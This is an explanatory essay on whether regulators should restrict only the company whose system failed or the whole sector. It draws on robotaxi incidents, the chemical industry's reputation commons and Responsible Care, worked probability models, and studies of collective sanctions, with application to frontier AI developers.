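# Should one AI developer's failure trigger restrictions on the whole sector?

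## Restricting one company or the whole sector

In April 2026 China stopped issuing new permits for robotaxis (driverless taxis) to any operator after one company's cars stalled across Wuhan, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). In November 2026 California barred only Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi firm, from its freeways after Waymo's cars kept driving into construction zones, according to ABC News's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

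The Chinese decision was a *sector-wide response*, a restriction or duty that applies to every company making similar systems, whether or not theirs failed. California's was a *firm-specific response*, a restriction, recall or investigation that applies only to the company whose system failed. Governments have had to choose between the two after chemical leaks, reactor accidents and oil spills. They now face the same choice with AI, both for operators of particular products such as driverless cars and for *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. People who disagree about the choice mostly disagree about two factual questions: how much one company's failure reveals about its rivals' systems, and whether companies take more or less care when all of them bear the consequences of one company's mistake.

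### From an investigation to a permanent rule

The narrowest response is an investigation, which restricts nobody. A recall goes further and obliges a company to repair a product already in use. After its cars drove into freeway construction zones in May 2026, Waymo filed a software recall for 3,871 vehicles with the US road-safety regulator, as Popa (2026) recounts in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Freeway rides resumed in late July, but three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on 5 November despite the repair. California then took the next step, suspending one firm from freeways.

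A suspension can cover part of a company's business or nearly all of it. This one was partial, and Waymo's cars still run on ordinary streets. In October 2023 a car from another robotaxi company, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, an incident that Gioino (2026) mentions in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. Cruise has since lost its permit to offer driverless cars to the public and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly document.

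The lightest sector-wide step is to inspect every firm. Companies keep operating, but each must show that its own system lacks the fault. Chinese regulators did something close to this after the failure in Wuhan, when three agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to carry out a full self-review. A freeze on new licences is the next step up, and it stops growth but leaves existing services alone. Under China's freeze, no operator could add cars, begin a new test project or enter a new city, but Pony AI and WeRide, two competitors of the company that failed, kept carrying passengers where they already operated.

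A halt for all companies also stops existing work, including work by companies with clean records. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the US government suspended exploratory deepwater drilling by every company in the Gulf of Mexico. A new permanent rule is broader still because it also binds companies founded later. In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted such rules for autonomous vehicles, raising safety requirements but also opening the state to larger driverless vehicles for freight and transit (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

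A restriction on the whole sector can be milder than one on a single company. Requiring every company to file crash reports, for example, is far less severe than taking away Cruise's permits. Regulators can also combine measures. After the failure in Wuhan, the Chinese authorities opened an investigation, suspended the service that had failed, had local governments conduct a review, and froze permits for all companies.

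### Temporary halts and lasting rules

A restriction can be a pause while investigators find out what happened or a rule with no end date, and the two need different justifications.

Regulators can justify a temporary halt on the grounds that other companies might share a fault, without showing that they do. In China, for example, robotaxi operators could not expand their fleets until the authorities had fully analysed the Wuhan outage, according to Smy in *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage*. By late July the permits were back in force, as San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

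A lasting rule needs a finding about what caused the failure. The Wuhan cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. They lost contact with the service's cloud servers, and their software stopped them where they were, according to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A draft national standard completed in June 2026 covers this case. It requires a car that loses communications to cope with its own on-board system and not leave the problem to a remote operator. The standard would bind every maker for as long as it was in force, including makers whose cars had never stalled.

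California's order against Waymo has no fixed end date. It lasts until the company gives the DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which might take weeks or much longer.

Officials can decide on a restriction after the event, as they did in both robotaxi cases, or commit to it in advance. A *trigger* is an event or test result that brings a restriction into force under an existing rule. A regulator might announce that any operator with three work-zone incursions in a month will lose its freeway permit. *Coordinated pausing*, a proposal of this kind, would have all frontier developers halt similar work when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

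### How one firm's failure reaches the others

*Spillover* is harm that one firm's failure causes to other firms. For example, news of contaminated spinach once hurt sales of all salad products, including those of firms with no contamination (Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*). Researchers often measure spillover by the *abnormal return* on rivals' shares, which is the difference between how much the shares actually moved and how much they would be expected to move given the market as a whole. If a company's shares normally move by the same percentage as the market, but fall 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, the abnormal return is minus 3%.

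Part of a spillover may come from the authorities' response rather than the accident. Shares in Pony AI and WeRide fell around 2% in a day, and Baidu's fell as much as 3.9%, when news of the permit freeze came out four weeks after the cars stalled.

A *reputation commons* is a reputation that the firms in an industry share because outsiders cannot tell them apart, so one firm's failure damages them all. The word "commons" comes from shared pastures and fishing grounds, which each user has a reason to overuse because the others bear most of the damage. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) recounts how Dow Canada, a chemical company, measured opinion at different distances from its plants in the early 1980s. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself. Those farther away judged Dow by the image of the whole industry, and the good conduct of its own plants made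 almost no difference. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, one that depends on the worst contributor rather than the average.

Companies share a reputation more in some industries than in others. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, compares chemical makers with drug makers. Both industries' products have done widely publicised harm, but the public regards drug makers much more kindly. She argues that patients feel the benefit of a medicine directly, whereas chemical firms sell mostly to other manufacturers, so most people know the chemical industry by its accidents and see it as one body.

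A *shared-fate industry* is one in which every firm can lose its customers or its permission to operate because of an accident at one firm. American nuclear operators came to see themselves this way after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A shared reputation is one cause of a shared fate. Another is the government's inability to tell which firms are responsible for a harm. Barnett and King give the example of Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste dumps. The government could not work out which companies had contributed to the dumps, so it charged a fee to all chemical producers.

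*Comparability* is the degree to which competing systems share the design, data, components or practices that caused a failure. After Wuhan, the question was whether Pony AI's and WeRide's cars would also stop in place if they lost their connection. If so, the fault was a *common-cause flaw*, a defect that several firms' systems have for the same reason, such as a common supplier or an industry practice. Comparability depends on how the systems work, while a reputation commons depends on what outsiders can see, so the public may lump together companies whose systems have little in common, or keep trusting a company whose product has the same hidden defect as the one that failed.

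*Free riding* means benefiting from others' safety efforts without contributing to them. A chemical firm that stays out of its industry's safety programme still gains when the programme reassures people living nearby. *Moral hazard* means taking less care because others bear part of the losses from failure, as when a fully insured driver stops locking the car. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, sees both problems in voluntary programmes. Firms can free ride because nobody can force them to join. Firms that do join can cite their membership in court as a sign of diligence, and the protection this gives them is a reason to spend less on safety.

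### Who can impose a collective response

Regulators can restrict a company or a sector only as far as the law allows. Chinese ministries could freeze permits nationwide. The United States, as Gioino points out, had no federal law on the safety of autonomous vehicles, so California's order applied only within the state, and Waymo itself chose to pause freeway rides in its other markets. Legislators can tax or license an entire industry, which regulators often cannot do. The US Congress imposed the Superfund fee, for example.

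Insurers can refuse cover without proving fault. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, one broker said the disaster had given underwriters "an excuse to say no", and Barnett and King report that underwriters grew wary of any operation involving chemicals, even where it posed no hazard to the public. Customers can penalize a whole industry by no longer buying its product, as salad buyers did. Campaigners more often choose one conspicuous target. Protesters against working conditions singled out Nike and Starbucks, whose suppliers were no worse than their rivals' and sometimes better, and every other firm in those trades then had to consider that it might be next.

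Lenox explains this pattern by whether outsiders can judge a firm's performance and whether they can tell the firm apart from its competitors. When they can do neither, pressure falls on the largest and most visible firm, or on the whole industry because of a few poor performers.

An industry can also regulate itself, usually through its trade association. Antitrust law leaves the association few ways to punish a member, because competitors may not jointly boycott one another. Members can also quit, and the association depends on their dues.

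### Bhopal and the founding of Responsible Care

On 3 December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, in what Barnett and King call the most deadly industrial accident on record. Chemical companies elsewhere realised, as a Dow executive later recalled, that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Canada's producers acted first. Their trade association had written a one-page policy statement on "Responsible Care" in 1979, but it was not binding, and several members balked at signing because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. In 1984, after Bhopal and an opinion poll that revealed wide distrust, the association made commitment to the statement a condition of membership, hoping to forestall restrictive regulation, as Moffet and colleagues describe.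 The main US association, then the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, followed. In 1989 its board voted to make *Responsible Care*, by then a full safety and environment programme with codes of practice, a condition of membership from 1990. The first code dealt with telling neighbours about risks and preparing for emergencies. Enforcement was weak. According to Nash, members had no deadline until 1996, when the board set one for the end of 1999, and in the early years only a hired consultant knew how far each company had got. Researchers have argued ever since over whether the programme made plants safer or only improved the industry's standing.

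### The case for each response

Supporters of restricting only the company that failed can point out that it is the only one with evidence against it. A narrow order penalizes the firm whose choices led to the failure and lets careful rivals take its customers, which rewards care. It also keeps safe services available to the public. Waymo alone carries more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, and halting all operators of that size would remove the safe services along with the unsafe one. Lenox adds that where outsiders have good information about each firm, they can press the poor performers and reward the good ones, which gives firms a reason to improve without any agreement among competitors.

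The argument for restricting every company starts from the first days after a failure, when nobody yet knows the cause. Restricting only one company is a guess that the cause lies inside it. Barnett and King give a reason to doubt that guess. Firms in the same industry make close substitutes, so they tend to use similar processes, and news about one reflects to some degree on all. If the flaw is common to the sector, an order against one company leaves it in every other firm's product until the next accident exposes it. Officials can lift a needless pause after some months of lost business, but they cannot undo an accident. A common policy is also easier to administer and leaves less room for corruption, and companies that know they will all be restricted if the weakest one fails have a reason to monitor it.

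## What one firm's failure reveals about its rivals

When Baidu's robotaxis stalled across Wuhan, Pony AI's and WeRide's cars kept running. Chinese officials had to decide what the failure implied about those rivals. Regulators have little evidence at that stage, because the rivals have clean records but build much the same product. Economists have a theory of how outsiders judge the members of a group after some of them misbehave, and basic probability helps show when that judgement is right.

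### Why outsiders judge a member by its group

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; journal version 1996), the economist Jean Tirole set out to explain why corruption persists in some societies and fades in others. He starts from the fact that outsiders see only part of each group member's past conduct, so they use the group's record to fill in the rest. The group's record would add nothing if outsiders could see everything a member had done, and members would have no reason to protect the group's good name if nobody could trace their conduct back to them.

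In Tirole's model, every supplier meets a new customer in each period. The customer can offer a demanding job, which benefits the customer if the supplier is honest but causes a large loss if the supplier cheats, or a lesser job in which cheating does less damage. Some suppliers never cheat and some always do. The rest, the opportunists, weigh the gain from cheating against the harm to their reputation. Customers sometimes learn that a supplier has cheated before, and the more often it has cheated, the more likely they are to find out. Otherwise they see a clean record, which may mean that the supplier has never cheated or that they didn't hear about it.

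The value of a clean record depends on the rest of the group. Write α for the share of honest suppliers, β for the share who always cheat, γ for the share of opportunists, and Y for the average chance that a cheat's past stays hidden. If the opportunists are behaving, a supplier with a clean record is honest with probability

$$\frac{\alpha+\gamma}{\alpha+\gamma+\beta Y}$$

and if the opportunists are cheating, the probability is

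$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(\beta+\gamma)Y}$$

Suppose 30% of a group of suppliers are honest, 20% are dishonest and 50% are opportunists, and past cheating stays hidden half the time. A supplier with a clean record will then deal honestly 89% of the time if the opportunists behave, and 46% of the time if they cheat.

The same people with the same temptations can end up in lasting trust or lasting distrust. An opportunist has something to lose by cheating when customers trust a clean record, but if they trust nobody, a clean record brings no benefit, so opportunists cheat and the distrust proves correct.

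Tirole also gives an example of how a group can get stuck with a bad reputation. Cheating becomes so profitable for one period that everyone then active cheats. The temptation returns to its old level afterwards, but trust never recovers. Customers cannot tell newcomers from the people who cheated, so they distrust both. Newcomers therefore gain nothing from honesty and start to cheat, and the next arrivals meet the same suspicion. A one-period crackdown does not break the cycle, though Tirole does not present this as a general result.

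By the same reasoning, a company founded after a disaster could start out with an undeserved bad reputation. The theory is less useful for technical failures, though. Tirole's suppliers choose how to behave, so the theory fits a failure that exposes bad habits across an industry, such as skimping on tests, but not one caused by a faulty part that two careful companies both bought. When Tirole applies the theory to business, the group is the workforce of a single firm. Customers know the firm's average quality but not which worker built their car. The firm protects its reputation by dismissing workers it catches producing bad goods, which competing companies cannot do to one another.

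### From a single firm to an industry

King, Lenox and Barnett extended the idea to industries in a 2002 book chapter, *Strategic responses to the reputation commons problem*. In their later study of the chemical industry, Barnett and King summarise the argument that a reputation commons exists only while observers cannot judge a firm independently of its rivals.

Barnett and King add that regulators or customers may penalise all firms together because they cannot tell which is at fault, as with the Superfund fee, or because a single policy is easier to run. For example, American water-pollution regulation often follows guidelines written for a whole category of industry.

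After an accident, officials may penalise a whole sector because they cannot tell which firms are safe or because they want one simple policy. In the first case, they can inspect the firms, and each one that passes weakens the case for penalising everyone. In the second, they would want the policy even if they knew exactly which firms were safe. That preference may justify a standing rule on what every plant can discharge into a river, but it is a poor reason to shut down a rival the week after someone else's accident, because it does not depend on believing the rival is dangerous.

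Outsiders can correctly infer some things about a firm's rivals from its failure, because rivals often work in similar ways. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, distinguish this real similarity from two other causes of a shared reputation. One is that outsiders can't tell firms apart. The other is that people give dramatic events too much weight when judging a group, because extreme cases come to mind easily.

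It is hard to tell from public reaction which of these is at work. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in 2010, an index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25%, although Yue and Ingram describe the accident as unique to BP. Their description implies that BP's rivals drilled differently, which few consumers could have checked. Share prices are ambiguous too. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that when Ford or Chrysler announced a recall, General Motors lost more than the recalling firm. General Motors might have gained customers from these recalls, but investors may have suspected that its cars had the same faults, or they may have expected stricter rules or fewer car buyers.

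*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the idea of a shared reputation to frontier developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer. He thinks ordinary users can judge the day-to-day reliability of competing AI products fairly well from reviews and published benchmarks. Business customers find this harder because the systems are complex, change quickly and come with little information about their training data. He thinks insurers could help by checking products and putting money behind their assessments.

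Frontier AI had not had a rare, severe accident when Trout wrote, so he reasons from nuclear power. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan all strengthened campaigns against nuclear power in other countries, including Germany and Switzerland. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet type that neither country operated, so that accident damaged nuclear power's reputation even where reactors had a different design.

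### A worked example

In one hypothetical robotaxi industry, the own-software industry, each company writes its own driving software and shares only a few parts with its rivals. In another, the common-supplier industry, the companies buy most of their software from one firm. The numbers that follow are also hypothetical.

In the own-software industry, there is a 2% chance of a common-cause flaw, which every company would have, and each company also has an 8% chance of a serious flaw of its own. In the common-supplier industry, those chances are 8% and 2% respectively. If *c* is the chance of a common-cause flaw and *s* is the chance that a company has a flaw of its own, a company's overall chance of being flawed is *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*. This is 9.8% in both industries, so a regulator who looked at companies one at a time would see no difference between them.

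Now one company fails, and investigators confirm that its cars had a serious flaw. To find the chance that a rival is flawed too, we can count across 10,000 pairs of companies from the own-software industry. In 200 pairs, a common-cause flaw affects both companies. In the other 9,800, the first company has a flaw of its own in 784 cases, and its rival happens to have one too in about 63 of those. The first company is therefore flawed in 984 pairs, and its rival is also flawed in about 263 of them, so the chance is about 27%.

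In the common-supplier industry, a common-cause flaw affects both companies in 800 pairs. The watched company has a flaw of its own in another 184, and its rival does too in about 4 of those. The rival is flawed in 804 cases out of 984, or 82%. The general formula for the rival's chance, *q*, is

$$q=\frac{c+(1-c)s^2}{c+(1-c)s}$$

If the companies share nothing, *c* is zero and *q* equals *s*, so the failure doesn't change the rival's chance. The more likely common-cause flaws are relative to separate ones, the closer *q* comes to 100%. The formula assumes that both kinds of flaw are equally likely to lead to an accident.

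### Halting, inspecting or leaving alone

Whether to halt the rival also depends on how much harm each choice would do. Suppose a flawed rival left running does 100 units of harm (*H*), and halting it causes 40 units of harm (*K*) in lost service and income, whether or not it is flawed. Halting at once gains *qH* − *K* on average, which is positive only if *q* is greater than *K*/*H*, here 40%. A halt loses 13 units in the own-software industry and gains 42 in the common-supplier industry. The same accident therefore justifies a firm-specific response in the first industry and a sector-wide response in the second.

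Inspection improves both results. Suppose a perfect, instant inspection costs 5 units (*I*). The regulator then halts only flawed rivals, saving 100 − 40 = 60 units each time, so the average gain is *q*(*H* − *K*) − *I*. This is 11 units in the own-software industry and 44 in the common-supplier industry.

Real inspections take time. Suppose a fifth (*f*) of the harm, and a fifth of the cost of halting, would occur before the inspection ends. If the rival keeps running during the inspection, the regulator can save only four-fifths of the 60 units. The gains drop to 7.8 and 34, and halting at once now beats inspecting first in the common-supplier industry. An instant inspection that missed one flaw in five would produce the same figures.

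The regulator can also halt the rival during the inspection and lift the halt if the rival is sound. A sound rival then loses only 8 units, a fifth of the loss from a full halt. The table compares these options with leaving the rival alone.

| Response | Average gain | Own software (*q* = 27%) | Common supplier (*q* = 82%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at once, no inspection | *qH* − *K* | −13 | +42 |
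| Instant inspection, halt if flawed | *q*(*H* − *K*) − *I* | +11 | +44 |
| Slow inspection, rival keeps running | (1 − *f*)*q*(*H* − *K*) − *I* | +7.8 | +34 |
| Slow inspection, rival halted meanwhile | *q*(*H* − *K*) − (1 − *q*)*fK* − *I* | +5.2 | +43 |

The gap between the last two rows is *f*(*qH* − *K*), which is positive under the same condition as before, when *q*, the rival's chance of being flawed, exceeds *K*/*H*. A regulator should therefore inspect the rivals if inspection costs little compared with what it could save, and halt them during the inspection only if *q* exceeds *K*/*H*. With these numbers, it would halt the common-supplier companies while checking them and let the own-software companies carry on.

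Comparability has the largest effect here, raising *q* from 27% to 82% with no change in how often companies are flawed. Researchers have begun to measure how similar AI models are in this respect. The speed of inspection matters most where comparability is high. In the common-supplier industry, halting the rivals at once is better than letting them run during an inspection if more than about 5% of the harm would occur before the result. In the own-software industry, inspecting while the cars keep running is worth its cost unless more than two-thirds of the harm would occur before the result.

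The size of the harm can override both. If a flawed rival would do 1,000 units of harm and everything else stays the same, the threshold for a halt falls from 40% to 4%. Halting at once then beats a slow inspection with the cars running, even in the own-software industry, by 227 units to 200. But every company already had a 9.8% chance of a flaw before anyone failed, so on those numbers the regulator should have halted the whole industry before the accident. People who believe that a flawed AI system could cause a catastrophe are often in this position. Their argument for restricting other developers does not depend on one developer's failure, though the failure may make restriction politically easier.

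Regulators can also learn a lot by investigating the failed company. If investigators in the common-supplier industry trace the accident to the shared software, the rival's chance of being flawed rises from 82% to 100%. If they trace it to something only the failed company did, that chance falls back to its pre-accident level of about 9.8%. In that case, a halt would lose about 30 units, and an inspection would gain less than one.

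### How far to trust the example

A regulator has to estimate *c* and *s*, because serious accidents are rare and companies know more about their own systems than officials do. The estimates can be too high or too low. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for frontier AI, raises the possibility that a regulator or insurer greatly overestimates how likely or how severe an AI catastrophe would be. In the worked example, overestimating the harm does as much damage as overestimating the probability. If a flawed robotaxi company would do 45 units of harm instead of 100, the threshold for a halt would be 89%, and halting even the common-supplier rivals would lose more than it saved.

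Rough knowledge is often enough, however. A regulator who believes only that the rival's chance is between 50% and 90% can be confident that it exceeds the 40% threshold. If an instant inspection is possible, the regulator can manage with even less precision, because with the original numbers inspecting is the best response whenever the rival's chance is between about 8% and 88%. The decision is hard when the plausible range straddles the threshold and nobody can inspect quickly.

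The rival's clean record is also evidence, but the formula for *q* does not include it. Suppose that half of all flawed systems would have failed visibly by now. The rival's clean record then lowers its chance of being flawed from 27% to 15% in the own-software industry, and from 82% to 69% in the common-supplier industry. A clean record is much weaker evidence for a rival with a few dozen cars than for one with thousands, because a flaw has had fewer chances to show.

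One company's failure can be informative about its rivals even when they share no parts. Suppose that companies' flaws are separate, but the regulator does not know how common flaws are in the industry and thinks it equally likely that 2% or 18% of companies are flawed. Each company then starts with a 10% chance of being flawed. A flaw at one company is nine times as likely if the higher rate is true, so after the failure a rival's chance rises to about 16%. This resembles Tirole's mechanism, in which outsiders learn about a group from one member. Proof that the designs are separate therefore does not completely clear the rivals.

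The example weighs harm against cost, but some harm is permanent, while a regulator can lift a halt. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a single firm, such as an AI developer, that decides how far to scale up a technology when scaling up is irreversible. The firm and the regulator learn whether the technology is dangerous both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up risks spreading something harmful that nobody can withdraw, and waiting delays the benefits.

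Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast the technology can grow that changes as news comes in, gives the regulator the best guaranteed result. This holds whatever the firm privately knows, and even if the firm cares too little about harm to others. The adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. A firm that holds back today keeps the option of stopping tomorrow if the news is bad. Waiting also gives time to develop protections, and Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for harms being harder to mitigate once a technology is widespread.

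The model has only one firm, so it cannot show how much one company's failure should tighten the limit on another. It does support a response between leaving rivals alone and halting them. China's freeze on new robotaxi permits was a limit of this kind, since it stopped growth but left existing cars on the road. A pause keeps options open, but that is useful only if officials learn more in the meantime. If nobody is inspecting the rivals or investigating the accident, officials will be no better informed when the pause ends.

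Halting robotaxis can also cause harm if their passengers switch to cars that crash more often. Adding 30 units for this harm to the 40 units of lost service raises the threshold for a halt from 40% to 70%. The common-supplier rivals are still above it at 82%, but they fall just below it at 69%, the figure that accounts for their clean records. The example also holds each company's chance of a flaw fixed, although a rule that halts everyone might make companies more careful or less.

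Frontier AI may remain dangerous during a halt. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which some chance of catastrophe remains while development is paused, and falls only as safety knowledge grows. A pause therefore lowers the total chance of catastrophe only if the future danger it removes is greater than the danger during the pause. In one scenario, pausing at a stage called the Automated Coder cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, to 15%, and no later start does better. Starting later is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge would have gone out of date. Under such assumptions, a well-timed pause cuts the chance from 75% to 27%, compared with 30% otherwise. All of these gains come from what researchers learn during the pause. If one developer's failure led to a halt that also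 stopped its rivals' safety research, the public would face the danger during the pause and get little protection in return.

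## How a shared penalty changes each firm's incentives

In the worked example, each robotaxi company had a fixed chance of a flaw, whatever rule the regulator chose. Real companies can lower that chance by spending more on safety, and they have more reason to do so when it saves them more money. A sector-wide halt makes a failure cost the industry more, but it can still give each company less reason to prevent one.

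### What a company saves by being careful

Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of a serious failure in a year, and one company's failure doesn't make another's more likely. A halt costs a company $100 million. If the regulator halts only the company that failed, each company expects to lose $10 million a year, and a company that cuts its chance of failure from 10% to 9% saves $1 million.

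Now suppose that any failure halts all five. A company's care makes a difference only in years when its four rivals all avoid failure, because otherwise the halt comes anyway. The chance of that is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so the same improvement saves the company only $656,000. A safety measure that costs $800,000 and removes one point of risk is worth buying under the firm-specific rule but not under the sector-wide one. In general, if *n* companies each fail with probability *p* and a halt costs *L*, cutting a company's own chance of failure by an amount *d* saves it

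$$d\,(1-p)^{n-1}L$$

instead of *dL*. The companies also face halts more often. There is a 41% chance that at least one of the five fails, so each expects to lose $41 million a year instead of $10 million. Each pays about four times as much for failures and has a third less reason to prevent its own.

The size of this effect depends on how many companies share the penalty and how often they fail.

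| Companies | Each one's chance of failing | Reward for own care, compared with a firm-specific halt | Chance that everyone is halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 96% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 66% | 41% |
| 5 | 20% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 1% | 83% | 18% |
| 20 | 10% | 14% | 88% |

A rule that halted five frontier developers would greatly weaken their incentive to be careful if models often triggered it, but barely weaken it if only a rare disaster did.

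*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) shows the same pattern in computer networks. A hacker who breaks into one machine can often reach the others, so protecting your own machine is worth less when other machines on the network are unprotected. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the benefit of protecting one more falls towards zero. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second disaster adds no damage to the first. The equivalent assumption here is that a second failure doesn't lengthen a halt already in force. If regulators did lengthen it, companies would have more reason to be careful.

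A shared halt can also make a company's safety spending worth more when its rivals spend on safety too. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 million a year and cuts a company's chance of failure from 20% to 5%. Under a firm-specific halt, the programme saves an expected $15 million, so every company buys it. Under a shared halt, it saves $12.2 million if all four rivals have bought it, but only $6.1 million if none has. The industry can therefore settle with either every company buying the programme or none buying it. Kunreuther and Heal give a similar example of two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage, when a bomb can arrive in a bag transferred from the other airline. Screening costs each airline 95 and is worth 100 if the other screens too, but only 80 if it doesn't. They suggest that a trade association could get airlines to screen by having its members refuse transferred bags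 from any airline that doesn't.

Comparability also affects how much a shared halt weakens incentives. In the common-supplier industry from the worked example, most of the risk comes from flaws that all the companies share, so a company's rivals seldom trigger a halt through flaws of their own. With five companies, and assuming every flaw leads to a failure, a shared halt leaves 92% of a company's reward for fixing its own flaws, compared with 72% in the own-software industry. A sector-wide halt therefore weakens incentives least in the industries where a regulator has the best reason to impose it.

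### Losing ground to competitors

A company that stops alone also loses customers to its rivals, some permanently. Suppose this accounts for $40 million of the $100 million that a halt costs it. If every company stops at once, customers have no rival to move to, and the halt costs each company $60 million. Cutting a company's chance of failure by one point then reduces its expected loss by $394,000, compared with $1 million under a firm-specific halt. Careful companies also lose the new business that a rival's failure would otherwise have brought them.

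A company that is behind in a technology race may even gain from a sector-wide halt. It has little revenue to lose, and if the rule covers only the most advanced systems, it can keep working and catch up while the leaders wait. It therefore has little reason to fear a failure of its own, which would mostly hurt the leaders.

### Reasons to watch rivals

A shared penalty gives each company a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. Under a firm-specific halt, a company gains nothing when a rival becomes safer, and may lose some customers it would have won. Under the shared halt in the first example, a one-point cut in a rival's risk saves the company $656,000, the same as a one-point cut in its own.

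A shared penalty gives companies a reason to share safety improvements. Suppose one of the five discovers a fix that would lower everyone's risk by one percentage point. Under the firm-specific rule, the fix cuts that company's expected loss by $1 million whether or not it tells the others. Under the shared rule, sharing the fix lowers the chance of a halt from 41% to about 37.6%, which cuts the company's expected loss by $3.4 million. A large company may also benefit from paying for a small one's safety work. If a halt would cost the leader $300 million and a small rival $10 million, lowering the small rival's risk by one point is worth about $2 million to the leader but only $66,000 to the rival.

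The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in 2003 that authorities might punish a group because its members "are in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals" (quoted in Chapkovski 2021, *Strike one hundred to educate one*). On this view, authorities can have reason to punish members who are not guilty of anything, because those members know more than the authorities do and can act sooner.

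In *Collective Sanctions and the Creation of Prisoner's Dilemma Norms*, Heckathorn (1988) argues that group penalties give members a reason to regulate one another, but that members can also revolt against the authority or do nothing and accept the penalties. Which choice is best for them depends on the group's size and cohesion. Companies facing a shared halt could likewise work together to get the rule repealed, or accept occasional halts as a normal part of doing business.

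In *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, Heckathorn (1989) also found that people's willingness to enforce a rule on others is more robust than their willingness to obey it. He thinks this hypocrisy can help cooperation get started. In the five-company example, a company that neglects its own testing still gains $656,000 for every point it gets a rival to remove, and complaining to the trade association may cost less than hiring a testing team.

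*Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (Miceli and Segerson, 2004) examines when it makes sense to punish a whole group for one member's offence. If the authorities have no way to find the offender, fining everyone deters offences just as well as fining one random member more heavily. If they can investigate, punishing an individual always deters better. Regulators usually know whose AI system failed, as they did when Baidu's cars stalled in Wuhan. The usual justification for collective punishment, that nobody knows who did it, therefore rarely applies to AI companies. The case for a shared penalty has to rest on shared flaws or on mutual monitoring, which Miceli and Segerson leave out of their basic model.

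Punishing a group can also restore deterrence when the culprit can't afford the full penalty, as Dillbary and Miceli (2023) show in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*. They don't recommend group punishment, and they warn that enforcers tend to ignore the harm to the innocent.

### Does mutual monitoring work?

Chapkovski tested collective penalties in a laboratory game with 108 people, played in groups of three for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. Each token in the fund paid half a token to each of the three players, so giving helped the group but cost the giver. A computer checked a group's contributions about a third of the time. Under individual sanctions, a player who had given fewer than 11 tokens lost 7. Under collective sanctions, all three lost 7 if any of them had given fewer than 11. In half of the treatments, players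 could also pay to fine one another, much as companies might put pressure on a laggard.

Collective sanctions didn't raise contributions in Chapkovski's experiment. Without fines between players, the average contribution was 8.2 tokens under individual sanctions and 8.1 under collective ones. With fines, the averages were 11.4 and 10.0. Chapkovski reports the second gap as statistically significant, but his basic regression, which accounts for each person making fifteen choices, estimates that collective sanctions reduced contributions by 0.7 tokens overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A large majority of players also called collective sanctions unfair.

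Companies may respond differently, because the penalty in the experiment was weak. A player who gave 11 tokens lost 5.5 on balance, while the average fine for giving nothing was about 2.3. A halt that takes away most of a company's income is a much stronger threat. The players also didn't know who their partners were, so they could not build the kind of relationship that competitors develop over many years.

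Microcredit provides a test of shared penalties. Many lenders make the members of a borrowing group responsible for one another's debts, expecting neighbours to choose reliable partners and chase late payers. *Group versus Individual Liability*, by Giné and Karlan, reports two randomised trials in the Philippines. When the lender dropped shared liability from existing groups, defaults did not rise, even in the long run, and the groups were larger after three years. When whole villages were assigned to one kind of loan or the other, defaults were no different. Groups in both trials kept meeting weekly, which may have been enough to keep people paying.

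*Group Lending under Dynamic Incentives as a Borrower Discipline Device* (Wydick, 2000) is more favourable to group lending. In its model, based on fieldwork with borrowing groups in Guatemala, peer monitoring and the threat of expulsion prevent some risky investments. AI companies can't make that threat because they have no way to expel a competitor from their industry.

### Who joins a common safety body

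A common safety body is the obvious way for companies to monitor one another, and they can expel a competitor from it. Any such body has a free-rider problem, and share-price studies suggest that chemical firms outside Responsible Care gained from the programme. Lenox explains that such bodies can survive anyway because some companies would lose so much from stricter regulation or public anger that membership is worthwhile for them even if others benefit without joining.

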